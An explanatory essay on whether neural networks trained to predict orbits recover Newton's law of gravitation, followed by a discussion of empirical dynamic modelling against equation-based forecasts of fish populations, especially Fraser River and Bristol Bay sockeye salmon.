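Isaac Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. It implies Kepler's laws of planetary motion and also covers problems that they do not, such as the tides and the path of a cannonball. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a neural network to predict orbits and then tested whether it had picked up Newton's law along the way. Unlike BACON and PySR, this network had no prepared table, only a record of where each body was at regular intervals.

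### Ten million solar systems

The network was a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. The team turned positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 astronomical units (2 million kilometres) wide, with one token per bin.

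The training data contained 20 billion tokens from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. Half of the sequences recorded positions every week and half every six months. The simulation left out the planets' weak pull on one another, so each planet followed an exact ellipse. Training adjusted the network's 109 million parameters, the numbers that determine its output.

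The network predicted orbits in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, meaning that its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions. Compared with a forecast that leaves the planet where it is, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

### The inductive bias probe

In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies, and it determines how they will move. A network could predict orbits by working out this state or by relying on other patterns in the positions. Accurate predictions alone do not show which method it uses, so Vafa and colleagues looked at how the network learned something new.

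Infinitely many rules fit any small set of examples, so a learner must favour some rules over others to predict new cases. This preference is its inductive bias. If a network has organised what it has learned around the physical state, it should generalise by state, giving nearly the same prediction for two planets in nearly the same state, whatever quantity it learns to predict from the examples.

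The probe worked as follows.

1. The researchers made up 100 small data sets of 100 examples each. In each data set, the outcome was a different weighted sum of the numbers that describe the state.
2. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each data set, which means that they trained it a little further on the new task.
3. All 100 copies made predictions for the same new inputs.
4. For each pair of inputs, the researchers measured how closely the predictions agreed across the copies.

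If m_D(x) is the prediction for input x by the copy trained on data set D, the measure for two inputs is

I(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −average over D of (m_D(xᵢ) − m_D(xⱼ))²

A value near zero means the copies nearly always treated the two inputs alike. The researchers then calculated the same measure for an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state. If the network generalised by state, its values would match the oracle's.

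The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly identical states. In the terms used for instance-based predictors, the probe reveals the network's implicit distance measure, which did not correspond to physical similarity.

The team's experiments with the board game Othello suggest how a network can predict so well without the full state. Transformers trained on lists of moves almost always predicted a legal next move. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the true one. The network had kept enough information about the board to predict legal moves. This partial information also helped when the transformer was fine-tuned to say which player had more pieces. It was right 95.6 per cent of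 the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one with no earlier training on the game.

### Five wrong laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues next tested the network's force predictions directly. They fine-tuned it on the true forces at 1 per cent of the points in our solar system's orbits, and it predicted the rest poorly. For a larger test, they trained it on the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems, together with two moments from each of 1,000 test systems. They then used PySR, the genetic search program, to find a formula that described the network's predictions. They repeated the search on five random samples of 1,000 predictions, which they called galaxies.

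| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁ × m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance, and none contains both masses. The force given by the second sample's formula can vary by at most a factor of 1.9, while distance alone makes the true force vary by a factor of about 20,000 across the orbit sizes in the simulation.

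The researchers conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. This may be too strong, since all five samples came from the predictions of one fine-tuned network. Perhaps no short formula fits those predictions, and the search found a different accidental fit each time. Either way, the predictions did not follow Newton's law.

For comparison, the team ran PySR on predictions for the same test points from k-NN with k = 2, which compared moments by their true states. This time the search found Newton's law in all five samples. Although nothing in the k-NN predictor referred to gravity, its predictions were close enough to the true forces for an equation search to recover the law.

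So storing examples did not prevent the law from being found, as long as the distance measure used the right quantities. The conditions suited k-NN, because the researchers tested it on the 5,000 moments whose states were most similar to those in the training data. It also received the masses, while the transformer had to infer them. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit around a much heavier star, so the positions do not reveal it. The two labelled moments from each test system were meant to supply some of the missing information.

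This disadvantage probably does not explain the whole failure. In the test on our solar system, the forces were scaled so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the effect of mass. The network still predicted them poorly. The team also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. The search then returned m₁ / exp(r), which at least falls with distance, but much too fast. Between 10 and 20 units it drops by a factor of 22,000, whereas the true force drops by a factor of four.

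The researchers gave a smaller version of the task to the language models OpenAI o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, but wasn't told that the ten values were forces. Most of their predictions of the force at the other 440 positions were poor, although their training text must have included Newton's law many times. These models are now well over a year old, and current models might do better, since GPT-6 has succeeded at recovering altered laws.

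### Bins and noise

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to three choices in the transformer's design. They kept the transformer but simplified the data to one planet per system, a single time interval and the same central mass throughout.

The first choice was to divide the coordinates into bins and treat each bin as a token. A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers, its embedding, which starts out random. Before training, the embeddings of two adjacent bins are therefore no more related than those of two bins at opposite ends of the solar system, and the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

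Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to test how well the network had learned the coordinate of each bin. The probe looks for a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers that matches the coordinate. An R² of 1 would be a perfect match, but in the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, R² was about 0.86. When Liu's team plotted a circular orbit using the recovered coordinates, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds. A network cannot reliably calculate an inverse-square force if its only record of distance is imprecise. The team acknowledges that the network might have stored the positions in a more complicated form that a linear probe would miss, but found that other settings gave a good linear map.

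They measured the effect of the settings on a simpler problem, a point moving back and forth along a line. With V bins and D training tokens, the shortfall from a perfect map was roughly

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the shortfall by about 2.5, and doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. The formula comes from small experiments with up to 1,024 bins. With 7,000 bins, the benefit of adding data eventually diminished, while cutting the number to 128 greatly improved the map. But coarse bins limit accuracy. If 128 bins covered the 100 astronomical units in the original experiment, each would be 0.78 units wide, more than three-quarters of the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

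The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that it doesn't have to learn which positions are close. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues found that the likely reason was the second design choice, training only on exact past positions. To forecast many steps ahead, a network has to use its own predictions as input, and small errors build up. In their experiments, the predicted planet often fell into the Sun or flew off into space. Bins reduce this problem because each prediction must be one of a fixed set of values.

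To remedy this, they added random noise to the past positions during training while still requiring the correct next position, which taught the network to recover from slightly wrong inputs. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 worked best, for orbits with an average radius of between 0.5 and 2 units. With the right amount of noise, the network forecast better with ordinary numbers than with bins at every size of training set. Without noise, bins could give better forecasts when the training set was large, as it had been in the original study.

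### Ellipses with 100 positions, forces with two

These two changes improved the forecasts, but the network still did not represent the force precisely. The third design choice was context length, the number of past positions the network can use.

Newton's laws need only two. If p(t) is the planet's position at time t and Δ is a short time step, then

p(t + Δ) ≈ 2p(t) − p(t − Δ) + Δ² × a(t), with a(t) = −GM × p(t) / r³

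Here M is the Sun's mass and a(t) is the acceleration due to its gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the last bends its path towards the Sun. With 100 past positions, a network can instead work out which ellipse the planet has been following and continue along it, without calculating a force.

Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths and used linear probes to look for quantities describing the ellipse and the force. The ellipse quantities were its long and short half-widths and a vector for its direction and elongation. The force quantities were its strength and its two components.

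| Past positions available | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 | more accurate |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 | less accurate |

A score of 0.9 leaves 10 per cent of the variation in the force unexplained, a hundred times as much as the 0.1 per cent left by a score of 0.999.

The network with the longer context predicted better, although it did not encode the force law. Liu and colleagues explain that fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from two, much as k-NN is less sensitive when it averages more neighbours. The ellipse is better for someone who only wants to know where the planet will be. The force would be more useful if, for example, another star passed nearby and the orbit stopped being an ellipse. The researchers expect a network that has learned the force to predict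 better in such unfamiliar situations, but they call this speculation.

The researchers describe the limit on context as a minimal assumption, but they chose two positions because they knew that Newton's equations require two. A network with so little input can hardly predict well without computing something close to the acceleration, so the design had already ruled out most other solutions. Because the central mass was fixed, the network also never had to learn how the force depends on mass.

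The results are compatible with the earlier study, because the two teams tested different things. A linear probe shows that the force can be extracted from a network's internal numbers. The inductive bias probe tests whether the network generalises by physical state when it learns a new task. A network could encode the force almost perfectly and still fail to use it on a new task.

### A network with the physics built in

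An earlier project recovered the law itself by building much more physics into the network. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) used positions and velocities for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. The data came from NASA's HORIZONS service and covered 1980 to 2013 at half-hour intervals. They trained the network on the first 30 years and kept the last three to check it.

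Their model was a graph network, which represents each body as a point and each pair of bodies as a link between two points. It calculated the motion in three steps.

1. For every pair, a small neural network took the displacement between the two bodies, along with one adjustable number for each body, and produced a vector to serve as the force.
2. The model applied the same vector in the opposite direction to the other body, as Newton's third law requires.
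3. It added up the vectors acting on each body and divided the total by that body's adjustable number. This is Newton's second law, force = mass × acceleration.

Training adjusted the small network and the 31 numbers until the calculated accelerations matched the data. Nobody had supplied the masses, but the 31 numbers came to represent them because of where the numbers appeared in the calculation. The researchers also rotated the system at random during training so that the network would not treat any direction as special.

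The trained network predicted accelerations with an error of around 0.2 per cent, but its orbits drifted from the true ones after several months. Lemos and colleagues then ran PySR on 500 outputs of the small network, allowing only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Of more than 100 million candidate equations, the one that best balanced accuracy and simplicity had the form of Newton's law.

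The formula predicted orbits more accurately than the network it came from. The researchers then replaced the small network with the formula and estimated the masses again. The average error in the masses fell from 9.1 to 1.6 per cent, and the predicted orbits were as good as those from Newton's law with the correct masses. There was no trade-off here between accuracy and readability, because the network had only approximated the law and the search for a simple formula removed many of its errors.

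Searching the orbits directly for the formula would have taken far longer. PySR has to try formulas one by one, while a neural network can improve all its parameters at once by following the slope of the error. Training the network first left PySR with the much smaller problem of finding a single function of two masses and a displacement.

This worked because the researchers had designed one part of the network to calculate the force and knew where to find it. The transformer had no such part. Lemos and colleagues say they could not have recovered the law without assuming Newton's second and third laws and that gravity acts the same way in every direction. The "30 years of observations" were positions that HORIZONS calculated from gravitational models fitted to observations, so the data already reflected the law that the search found. They were still a harder test than the simulations in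 the other two studies, because they covered 31 interacting bodies of unknown mass and forces of very different sizes.

### How far the comparison with stored examples goes

Unlike a nearest-neighbour method, a transformer does not keep its training examples and look them up. The orbit transformer had one parameter for roughly every 180 training tokens, so it could not have stored them all, and it predicted orbits in solar systems that were not in its training data.

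A transformer has a step called attention that resembles k-NN. It compares the current token with earlier ones and takes a weighted average of information from them, much as k-NN averages neighbours. But the earlier tokens come from the input sequence, not the training set. Training also determines what the network compares and averages, and the orbit transformer used 12 layers of such calculations. Forecasting models that copy from recent data resemble k-NN more closely.

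Neither k-NN nor a transformer has to represent a general law to predict accurately on cases like those in its training data, so accurate prediction on such cases is weak evidence that either contains one. None of these studies tested whether the orbit transformer fails in the same ways as k-NN, for example by levelling off outside the range of its data, so it would be a mistake to assume that it does.

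The transformer is also harder to inspect than k-NN, because there is no list of stored cases behind each prediction. It doesn't provide a readable formula either.

### Looking inside without knowing the answer

All three teams knew Newton's law before they began. Vafa and colleagues had to specify the physical state to test for it, which they list as a limitation. Liu and colleagues note the same limitation in linear probes, which require a person to know in advance what to look for. Liu's team found the ellipses because Kepler had described them four centuries earlier. If a network had learned an unknown law of nature, a probe for force or ellipses could return a low score without showing what the network had learned instead.

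A high score can mislead too. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that probes and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of neural networks whose parameters are still random. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found activity that seemed to reflect the people's emotions, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. The comparison between context lengths of 100 and two partly does this, since the same probes gave clearly different results for the two networks. The scores of about 0.9 are harder to interpret, because the force and the shape of the orbit are related and a network that encodes one will partly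 reveal the other.

Researchers have also tried to explain networks completely, without choosing a target quantity first. This was the main long-term aim of Anthropic's interpretability team, which wanted to break models into understandable components and describe how these interact. Such a complete account has proved difficult. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, towards work likely to help with AI safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* a year earlier.

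Other researchers are more optimistic about understanding a network's components. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, are easier to describe and predict than most of the field had assumed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to a language model's output. One neuron promotes the word "John" both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs seem unrelated, but its effect is the same each time. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. These findings make the parts of a network easier to understand, but a description of many thousands of neurons is still far from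 a short formula for what the network computes.

Another approach is to translate a network's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe the activity and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. A description that leaves out too much leads to a poor reconstruction, so training favours informative ones. This avoids the main weakness of probes, which is that someone must name a quantity in advance. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful, and the researchers check faithfulness by other methods. Both models start as copies of the network under study, so that network must be able to write. The orbit transformer can produce only coordinates, so the method would not work on it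 without major changes.

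## Forecasting fish populations with and without equations

Researchers could compare the orbit networks with Newton's law, but no known equation describes a fish population nearly so well. Ecologists have some candidate laws, such as the rule that a population in a constant environment grows or shrinks by a fixed proportion each year, but real environments change, and fish compete with and eat one another. Fishery managers still need forecasts to decide how many fish people may catch.

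Fishery managers usually rely on mechanistic models, which are equations whose terms stand for processes such as reproduction and crowding. Since 1990, the ecologist George Sugihara and colleagues have developed an instance-based alternative, now called empirical dynamic modelling (EDM). It finds past moments when the population was behaving much as it is now and averages what happened next.

### Describing the present by the recent past

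The latest count alone is a poor description of the present. A population of 5 million fish may be recovering from a crash or heading into one. A delay embedding therefore describes each moment by the last few counts:

x(t) = (N(t), N(t − 1), …, N(t − E + 1))

N(t) is the population at time t, and E, the embedding dimension, is the number of counts used to describe each moment. Each moment is a point in E-dimensional space, and similar moments lie close together.

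Past values can also stand in for unmeasured quantities. Two successive positions of a planet give its velocity, which is why two were enough for Newton's equations. Similarly, recent counts of a fish population contain some information about its predators and food. The mathematician Floris Takens proved in 1981 that, in a deterministic system without noise, enough past values of a single variable generally identify the state of the whole system. Real fish counts are short and noisy, so the theorem supports trying the method but doesn't guarantee that it will work.

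Sugihara and Robert May introduced the basic forecasting method, simplex projection, in 1990. It is a weighted form of k-NN applied to the embedded points. Edwards, Rogers and Holt (2024), in *Explaining empirical dynamic modelling using verbal, graphical and mathematical approaches*, set out its steps in full. The program finds the E + 1 points nearest to the present one, which is the smallest number that can surround a point in E dimensions. It then averages the values that followed them, with the weights

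wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ / d₁)

where dᵢ is the distance to the i-th neighbour and d₁ the distance to the nearest. The nearest neighbour always has a weight of 0.37, and one twice as far away has a weight of 0.14.

A simple equation can supply data for an example. In the logistic map, a population grows when it is small and shrinks when it is crowded:

N(t + 1) = r × N(t) × (1 − N(t)/K)

The growth rate is r, and K sets the scale. With r = 3.7, K = 1 and a starting value of 0.400, the equation gives

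0.400, 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444, 0.913, 0.293, 0.766, 0.664, 0.826, 0.532

Suppose a forecaster has these eleven counts but not the equation, and sets E to 2. The present is then the pair (0.532, 0.826), and its three nearest neighbours are these:

| Count and previous count | Distance from the present | Weight | Next count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.444, 0.861 | 0.095 | 0.37 | 0.913 |
| 0.664, 0.766 | 0.145 | 0.22 | 0.826 |
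| 0.368, 0.888 | 0.175 | 0.16 | 0.861 |

The forecast, a weighted average of the last column, is 0.877. The equation gives 0.921, so the forecast is about 5 per cent too low. No choice of weights could have made it exact, because 0.921 is higher than any count in the record.

The user normally chooses E by testing several values on known data. Edwards and colleagues did this with 100 simulated years of a salmon population, forecasting the change from one year to the next. The correlation between forecast and actual changes was 0.70 with E = 2 and peaked at 0.83 with E = 3. But when they converted the changes back into population sizes, which managers want to know, the correlation for E = 3 was only 0.54. The forecast for year 101 was minus 1,700 fish. The method allows negative populations, so the user has to prevent them, for example by forecasting the logarithm of the population.

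Overlapping embeddings can also spoil the accuracy test. When the program predicts the count for year 76 from the nearest neighbours of the point for year 75, one of those neighbours may be the point for year 76, which contains the answer. Edwards and colleagues found that rEDM, a popular EDM package, allowed this by default. In their example it affected two forecasts, one of which changed from 1.368 to 0.838 when they excluded that neighbour.

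Sugihara added a second method, the S-map, in 1994. It is the locally weighted regression described at the start, applied to the embedded points with the weights

wᵢ = exp(−θ × dᵢ / d̄)

where d̄ is the average distance. If θ is zero, every point counts equally and the same linear equation applies at all times. As θ rises, nearby points matter more and the equation changes with the state of the system. If this improves the forecasts, the user has evidence that the system is nonlinear, so that the effect of, say, an extra million fish depends on the conditions at the time. The S-map is easier to read than simplex projection, because each coefficient estimates how strongly one input affects the next value. However, the coefficients apply only near the present state.

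### When the correct equation lost

A mechanistic model can forecast worse than a search for similar moments, even when its equation is correct. In *Model-free forecasting outperforms the correct mechanistic model for simulated and experimental data*, Perretti, Munch and Sugihara (2013) compared the two approaches on populations simulated from known equations, with noise added. They gave the mechanistic model the correct equation and estimated its constants with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard technique that draws many possible values and favours those that make the data more probable. The estimates were often far from the true values, so the forecasts were poor. A method based on delay embedding gave the most accurate short-term forecasts, although it used only one of the system's several variables.

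The simulated populations were chaotic, meaning that they followed fixed rules but small differences in their state grew quickly. If two populations follow the logistic map with r = 3.7 and start at 0.40 and 0.41, they are still close after two steps, at 0.37 and 0.35, but after ten steps they are at 0.53 and 0.83.

Hartig and Dormann (2013), in *Does “model-free” forecasting really outperform the “true” model?*, attributed the result to the fitting procedure. They repeated the experiment with the logistic map, the simplest of the four models in the original study. They simulated 50 data sets of 100 steps each, with r = 3.7, and added observation noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 on a logarithmic scale, so that a typical count was wrong by about 20 per cent. They fitted the equation to the first 50 steps of each data set and tested it on the last 50.

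The original procedure again gave values of r that were too low. To explain why, Hartig and Dormann compared two ways of forecasting a chaotic population far ahead. Let X be the true population at some distant date, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A forecaster who always predicts μ makes an error of X − μ, which has a typical (root-mean-square) size of σ. Another forecaster runs the correct equation and gets the value Y. Because the equation is correct, Y has the same mean and standard deviation as X. Because the system is chaotic, a tiny error in the starting value has by now removed any correlation between them. The variance of the second forecaster's error is therefore

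Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y) = σ² + σ² − 0 = 2σ²

The typical error is √2 × σ, 41 per cent more than the error from ignoring the equation and predicting the mean.

A procedure that fits one long trajectory to 50 noisy counts runs into the same problem. With the correct r, the trajectory soon departs from the counts. With a lower r, the modelled population is stable and stays near the average, which is closer to the counts overall. The procedure then treats the remaining ups and downs as counting errors. Someone reading the fitted equation would conclude that the population was stable and the counts very inaccurate, when in fact the population was chaotic and the counts were more accurate than that. So a formula of exactly the right form can mislead a reader if its constants are wrong. A similar bias may affect real fisheries. Storch, Glaser and colleagues (2017), in *Stock assessment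 and end-to-end ecosystem models alter dynamics of fisheries data*, warn that the models managers use may make fish populations look steadier than they are.

The factor of √2 comes from relying on a single run. The same arithmetic applies to k-NN with k = 1, where copying one noisy outcome doubles the minimum squared error. Averaging M runs of the correct equation, each from a slightly different starting value, would reduce the squared error at long range to (1 + 1/M)σ². Simplex projection already averages several neighbours, so comparing it with a single run of an equation gives it a long-range advantage that comes from averaging rather than from doing without an equation.

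Hartig and Dormann took their remedy from Pisarenko and Sornette's *On Statistical Methods of Parameter Estimation for Deterministically Chaotic Time-Series*. They cut the 50 counts into ten pieces of five and fitted them with the same r and K, but a separate unknown starting value for each piece. Five steps leave little time for chaos to separate the fitted trajectory from the counts. The estimates of r were now almost unbiased, and the forecasts were only slightly worse than those made with the true constants. The short-term forecast errors were also smaller than those Perretti and colleagues had published for the model-free methods.

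This is strong evidence that the fitting procedure caused the failure in the logistic case. It is weaker evidence about the other three models, which Hartig and Dormann did not test, although they expected the same result. They also did not run the model-free methods. Their forecasts started from the true population size, as in the original study, whereas a fishery manager has only a noisy estimate. The fitting program also used the true size of the random disturbances to the population.

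In their rejoinder, Perretti and colleagues disputed that ecologists could ever have the true model, an idea they called "the true model myth". Cutting a series into pieces can correct an equation's constants but not its form. This argument applies to practically every real fishery, because nobody knows the correct equation for one. It favours forecasting from neighbours only if the record is long enough to contain similar moments and the available equations are badly wrong. It also changes the subject, since the original paper's title was about the correct model.

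A later paper in the dispute, *Why preferring parametric forecasting to nonparametric methods?*, defends equations even when they may be wrong. It argues that a forecaster can detect a poor equation with standard statistical checks and, if the equation passes, simulate data from it to measure how large the forecast errors tend to be. Its claim that forecasts from neighbours have unknown reliability is too strong, since anyone can test a neighbour method on past years that it has not used. But there is a real gap, as Edwards and colleagues were still suggesting ways in 2024 to construct confidence intervals for simplex projection and to check whether those intervals contain the true value as often as they should.

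### Nine stocks of sockeye salmon

Sockeye salmon hatch in fresh water, grow up at sea and return to their home river to breed and die. The number returning to the Fraser River in British Columbia is hard to predict. It was 1.4 million in 2009 and 28.3 million in 2010.

Forecasters often use the Ricker equation:

R = S × exp(a − bS)

S is the number of fish that spawned, and R is the number of their offspring that survive to return as adults, known as recruits. The constant a reflects how many recruits each spawner produces when there is plenty of room, and b reflects the effect of crowding. An extended version adds an environmental variable such as the sea temperature T:

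R = S × exp(a − bS + cT)

*Equation-free Mechanistic Ecosystem Forecasting using Empirical Dynamic Modeling* (Ye, Beamish and colleagues, 2015) compared these equations with EDM on the nine Fraser River stocks that historically had the most fish. Both approaches could use the number of spawners and the same environmental variables. EDM's forecasts were more accurate and more precise. Adding environmental variables significantly improved EDM's forecasts but not those of the extended Ricker equation.

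The form of the extended equation suggests a reason. If c is −0.2, one extra degree reduces the number of recruits by 18 per cent, whether there were a thousand spawners or a million. If warm water does more harm in some circumstances than in others, no single value of c is right. EDM uses past years with similar spawner numbers and temperatures, so the effect of temperature can vary with both. In a doctoral thesis, *Nonlinear Tools for a Nonlinear World*, Ye describes these effects as state-dependent.

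The researchers also made a forecast in advance for one stock, Late Shuswap, in 2014. UC San Diego's *New Technique Improves Forecasts for Canada’s Prized Salmon Fishery* gives the figures:

| | Millions of fish |
|---|---|
| EDM forecast | 4.5 to 9.1 |
| Official forecast | 6.9 to 20 |
| Actual return | about 8.8 |

Both ranges contained the result. The EDM range was about a third as wide, which would have been more useful for planning, but the actual figure came close to its upper end. One year for one stock doesn't establish whether such narrow ranges are reliable, and the comparison across nine stocks is better evidence.

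The researchers call EDM "mechanistic" as well as "equation-free", although mechanistic models normally consist of equations. They argue that EDM can reveal which factors drive a population. If adding sea temperature improves forecasts for years left out of the program's data, then temperature contains information about the salmon that the spawner counts lack. If only nonlinear methods can use this information, the effect of temperature probably depends on the state of the system. Forecasters often have to refit the Ricker equation or let its constants drift as conditions change. In *Predicting the Future in a Nonlinear World*, Ye, Deyle and Sugihara (2015) argue that an equation that needs this treatment is itself uninformative, because it follows the population without explaining it.

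The criticism of refitted equations is fair, but EDM supports only a modest claim about mechanism. It can indicate that temperature matters, and perhaps in which years it mattered most. Biologists still have to find out whether warm water kills young salmon directly, reduces their food or brings in predators, or whether temperature improves the forecasts only because it varies with the real cause.

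EDM also depends more on knowledge of salmon than Quanta Magazine (2015) suggested when it reported that the method "makes no assumptions about salmon biology". The researchers supplied counts of spawners and environmental measurements because biologists already considered them relevant. People therefore did part of the work by choosing the variables, as they had with BACON's table of planets.

### Later comparisons and use by managers

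Later work on salmon has been less favourable to EDM. *Assessing the impacts of environmental and ecological variables on the performance of Fraser sockeye salmon forecast* added five new variables, including the sea temperature in the Gulf of Alaska and the numbers of other salmon, to the existing forecasting equations. This improved both the Ricker equation and a similar one called the Power model. Environmental variables may therefore have failed to help the Ricker equation earlier partly because of which variables were chosen, and not only because of the equation's form.

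Ovando, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Improving forecasts of sockeye salmon (Oncorhynchus nerka) with parametric and nonparametric models*, ran a broader test in Bristol Bay, Alaska, the largest sockeye fishery in the world. They made forecasts for seven river systems for each year from 2000 to 2020, using only data from earlier years. The methods were EDM, two methods that combine many decision trees, and a dynamic linear model. That last model predicts the return of older fish from the number of their siblings that came back a year earlier:

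older fish this year = α + β × younger siblings last year

Here α and β can drift over time. Ye, Deyle and Sugihara consider this kind of equation unsatisfactory as science, but it predicted well. On the Kvichak River, its error was 31 per cent lower than that of a forecast that repeated the previous year's return. EDM was not the most accurate method in any of the seven river systems.

The test shows that a simple equation with a biological rationale can compete with more flexible methods. Fish that hatched in the same year faced many of the same hardships, so the number that return early already reflects much of what happened to the whole group. The test did not directly check the Fraser River result, because only the tree methods used environmental data. Choosing the best method for each river with hindsight reduced the error by an average of 15 per cent compared with the forecasts published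 at the time. Every method missed some of the large changes, and Ovando and colleagues concluded that further progress would probably require new kinds of data rather than more flexible models.

EDM has influenced fishery research more than it has influenced official forecasts. In 2015 Ye hoped that Canada would adopt it for the Fraser River after a review. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's official forecast for that year presented results from several model forms, including the Ricker, Power and Larkin equations. In 2024 Edwards and colleagues, from the department's Pacific Biological Station, wrote that they had studied EDM's potential for advising managers. They said that researchers still needed to investigate how it would directly inform decisions, and suggested that it might be most useful alongside mechanistic models.

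The Pacific sardine fishery in California illustrates one such combination. Managers had linked the permitted catch to sea temperature, but later studies questioned whether temperature was correlated with the number of young sardines. Ye, Deyle and Sugihara report that adding temperature to EDM, which searches for similar moments in the past, improved sardine forecasts even though a simple correlation was hard to find. This helped to justify including temperature in the Pacific Fishery Management Council's revised guidelines, which still adjust the catch according to a temperature index, using an explicit rule that fishers can read and check.

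### Fewer numbers and new conditions

In *Equation-free modeling unravels the behavior of complex ecological systems*, a commentary on the Fraser River study, DeAngelis and Yurek (2015) call EDM promising but also defend the role of equations in ecology. They write that equations are "compact representations of an enormous amount of empirical data". Scientists can also analyse equations mathematically and use them to state hypotheses precisely enough for others to test.

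The Ricker equation is compact, with only two constants, and a biologist can use one of them, b, to calculate the number of spawners that would produce the most recruits, which is 1/b. EDM provides no such formula. But the equation would barely shorten a description of the data if its errors were nearly as large as the original numbers, so its value as a summary depends on how well it fits. Ye and colleagues point out that even a good fit to past years doesn't guarantee good forecasts.

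Hartig and Dormann raise a different advantage, that mechanistic models can transfer to new settings. Suppose a government halves the permitted catch for the first time. In a model with a separate term for fishing, the forecaster can halve that term and calculate the result. A neighbour method has no past years with so little fishing to use. The forecaster could borrow records from another fishery, but would then have to argue that the two were comparable. Dormann later made the general claim with Bouchet, Peterson and colleagues in *Better Model Transfers Require Knowledge of Mechanisms* (2019).

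The advantage holds only if the model is right about the new conditions as well as the old ones. *Forecasting unprecedented ecological fluctuations* (2020) criticizes both approaches because EDM can extrapolate badly, while fitted equations can match current conditions too closely and then fail in rare, extreme events. A mechanistic model at least lets the forecaster state what would change and what would stay the same, so that others can dispute those claims.

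### Seeing and removing the neighbours

Like any neighbour method, an EDM program can display the past episodes used to make a forecast. *Interpretable, non-mechanistic forecasting using empirical dynamic modeling and interactive visualization* (Mason, Berrington de Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes EpiForecast, a web tool built to do this. Its main example is deaths from all causes in the United States rather than fish, but the method is essentially simplex projection.

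The tool marks the most similar past episodes on a chart of the whole series and shades the range of what followed them, with darker shading where episodes agree or have more weight. A second chart overlays the episodes so that the user can compare them with recent weeks. A third shows how far each one is from the present. Pointing at an episode in one chart highlights it in the others, and right-clicking it removes it from the forecast.

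Mason and colleagues describe an official who wants to forecast deaths on 6 September 2019. The tool finds similar episodes on the falling side of a peak in 2014, on the rising sides of peaks in 2016 and 2017, and at a low point in 2018. The official knows that deaths tend to increase over the years, so they decide that 2014 is no longer relevant and switch that episode off. If they expected another particularly deadly flu season like that of winter 2017–18, they could keep only the 2017 episodes. The official is unsure, so they keep all seven remaining episodes and export a forecast for each.

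The separate forecasts can be more informative than their average. In another example from the tool, deaths rose and then fell after some episodes, but fell slowly and then rose after others. The average ran between the two and resembled neither, so a user who saw only the average would miss that the record supported two quite different futures.

This answers the charge that neighbour methods are black boxes, at least for a single forecast. The official didn't need to understand an equation to notice that an episode from 2014 was out of date. However, someone who wants a particular forecast can keep removing neighbours until it appears. The official's reason for dropping 2014 also applies to some extent to every old episode, so removing the upward trend from the data before searching for neighbours would be more consistent. Mason and colleagues illustrate how an analyst might use the tool,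 but they did not test whether analysts make better forecasts with it. Researchers have studied more directly whether examples help people judge a prediction.

The method works badly when the present has no precedent. If a series has a strong trend, its latest values may lie outside the range of the stored ones, and even the nearest neighbours may not be similar. When COVID-19 arrived, for example, the number of deaths followed a path that the earlier record did not contain. In such cases the program still finds the nearest episodes and averages what followed them, however little they resemble the present.

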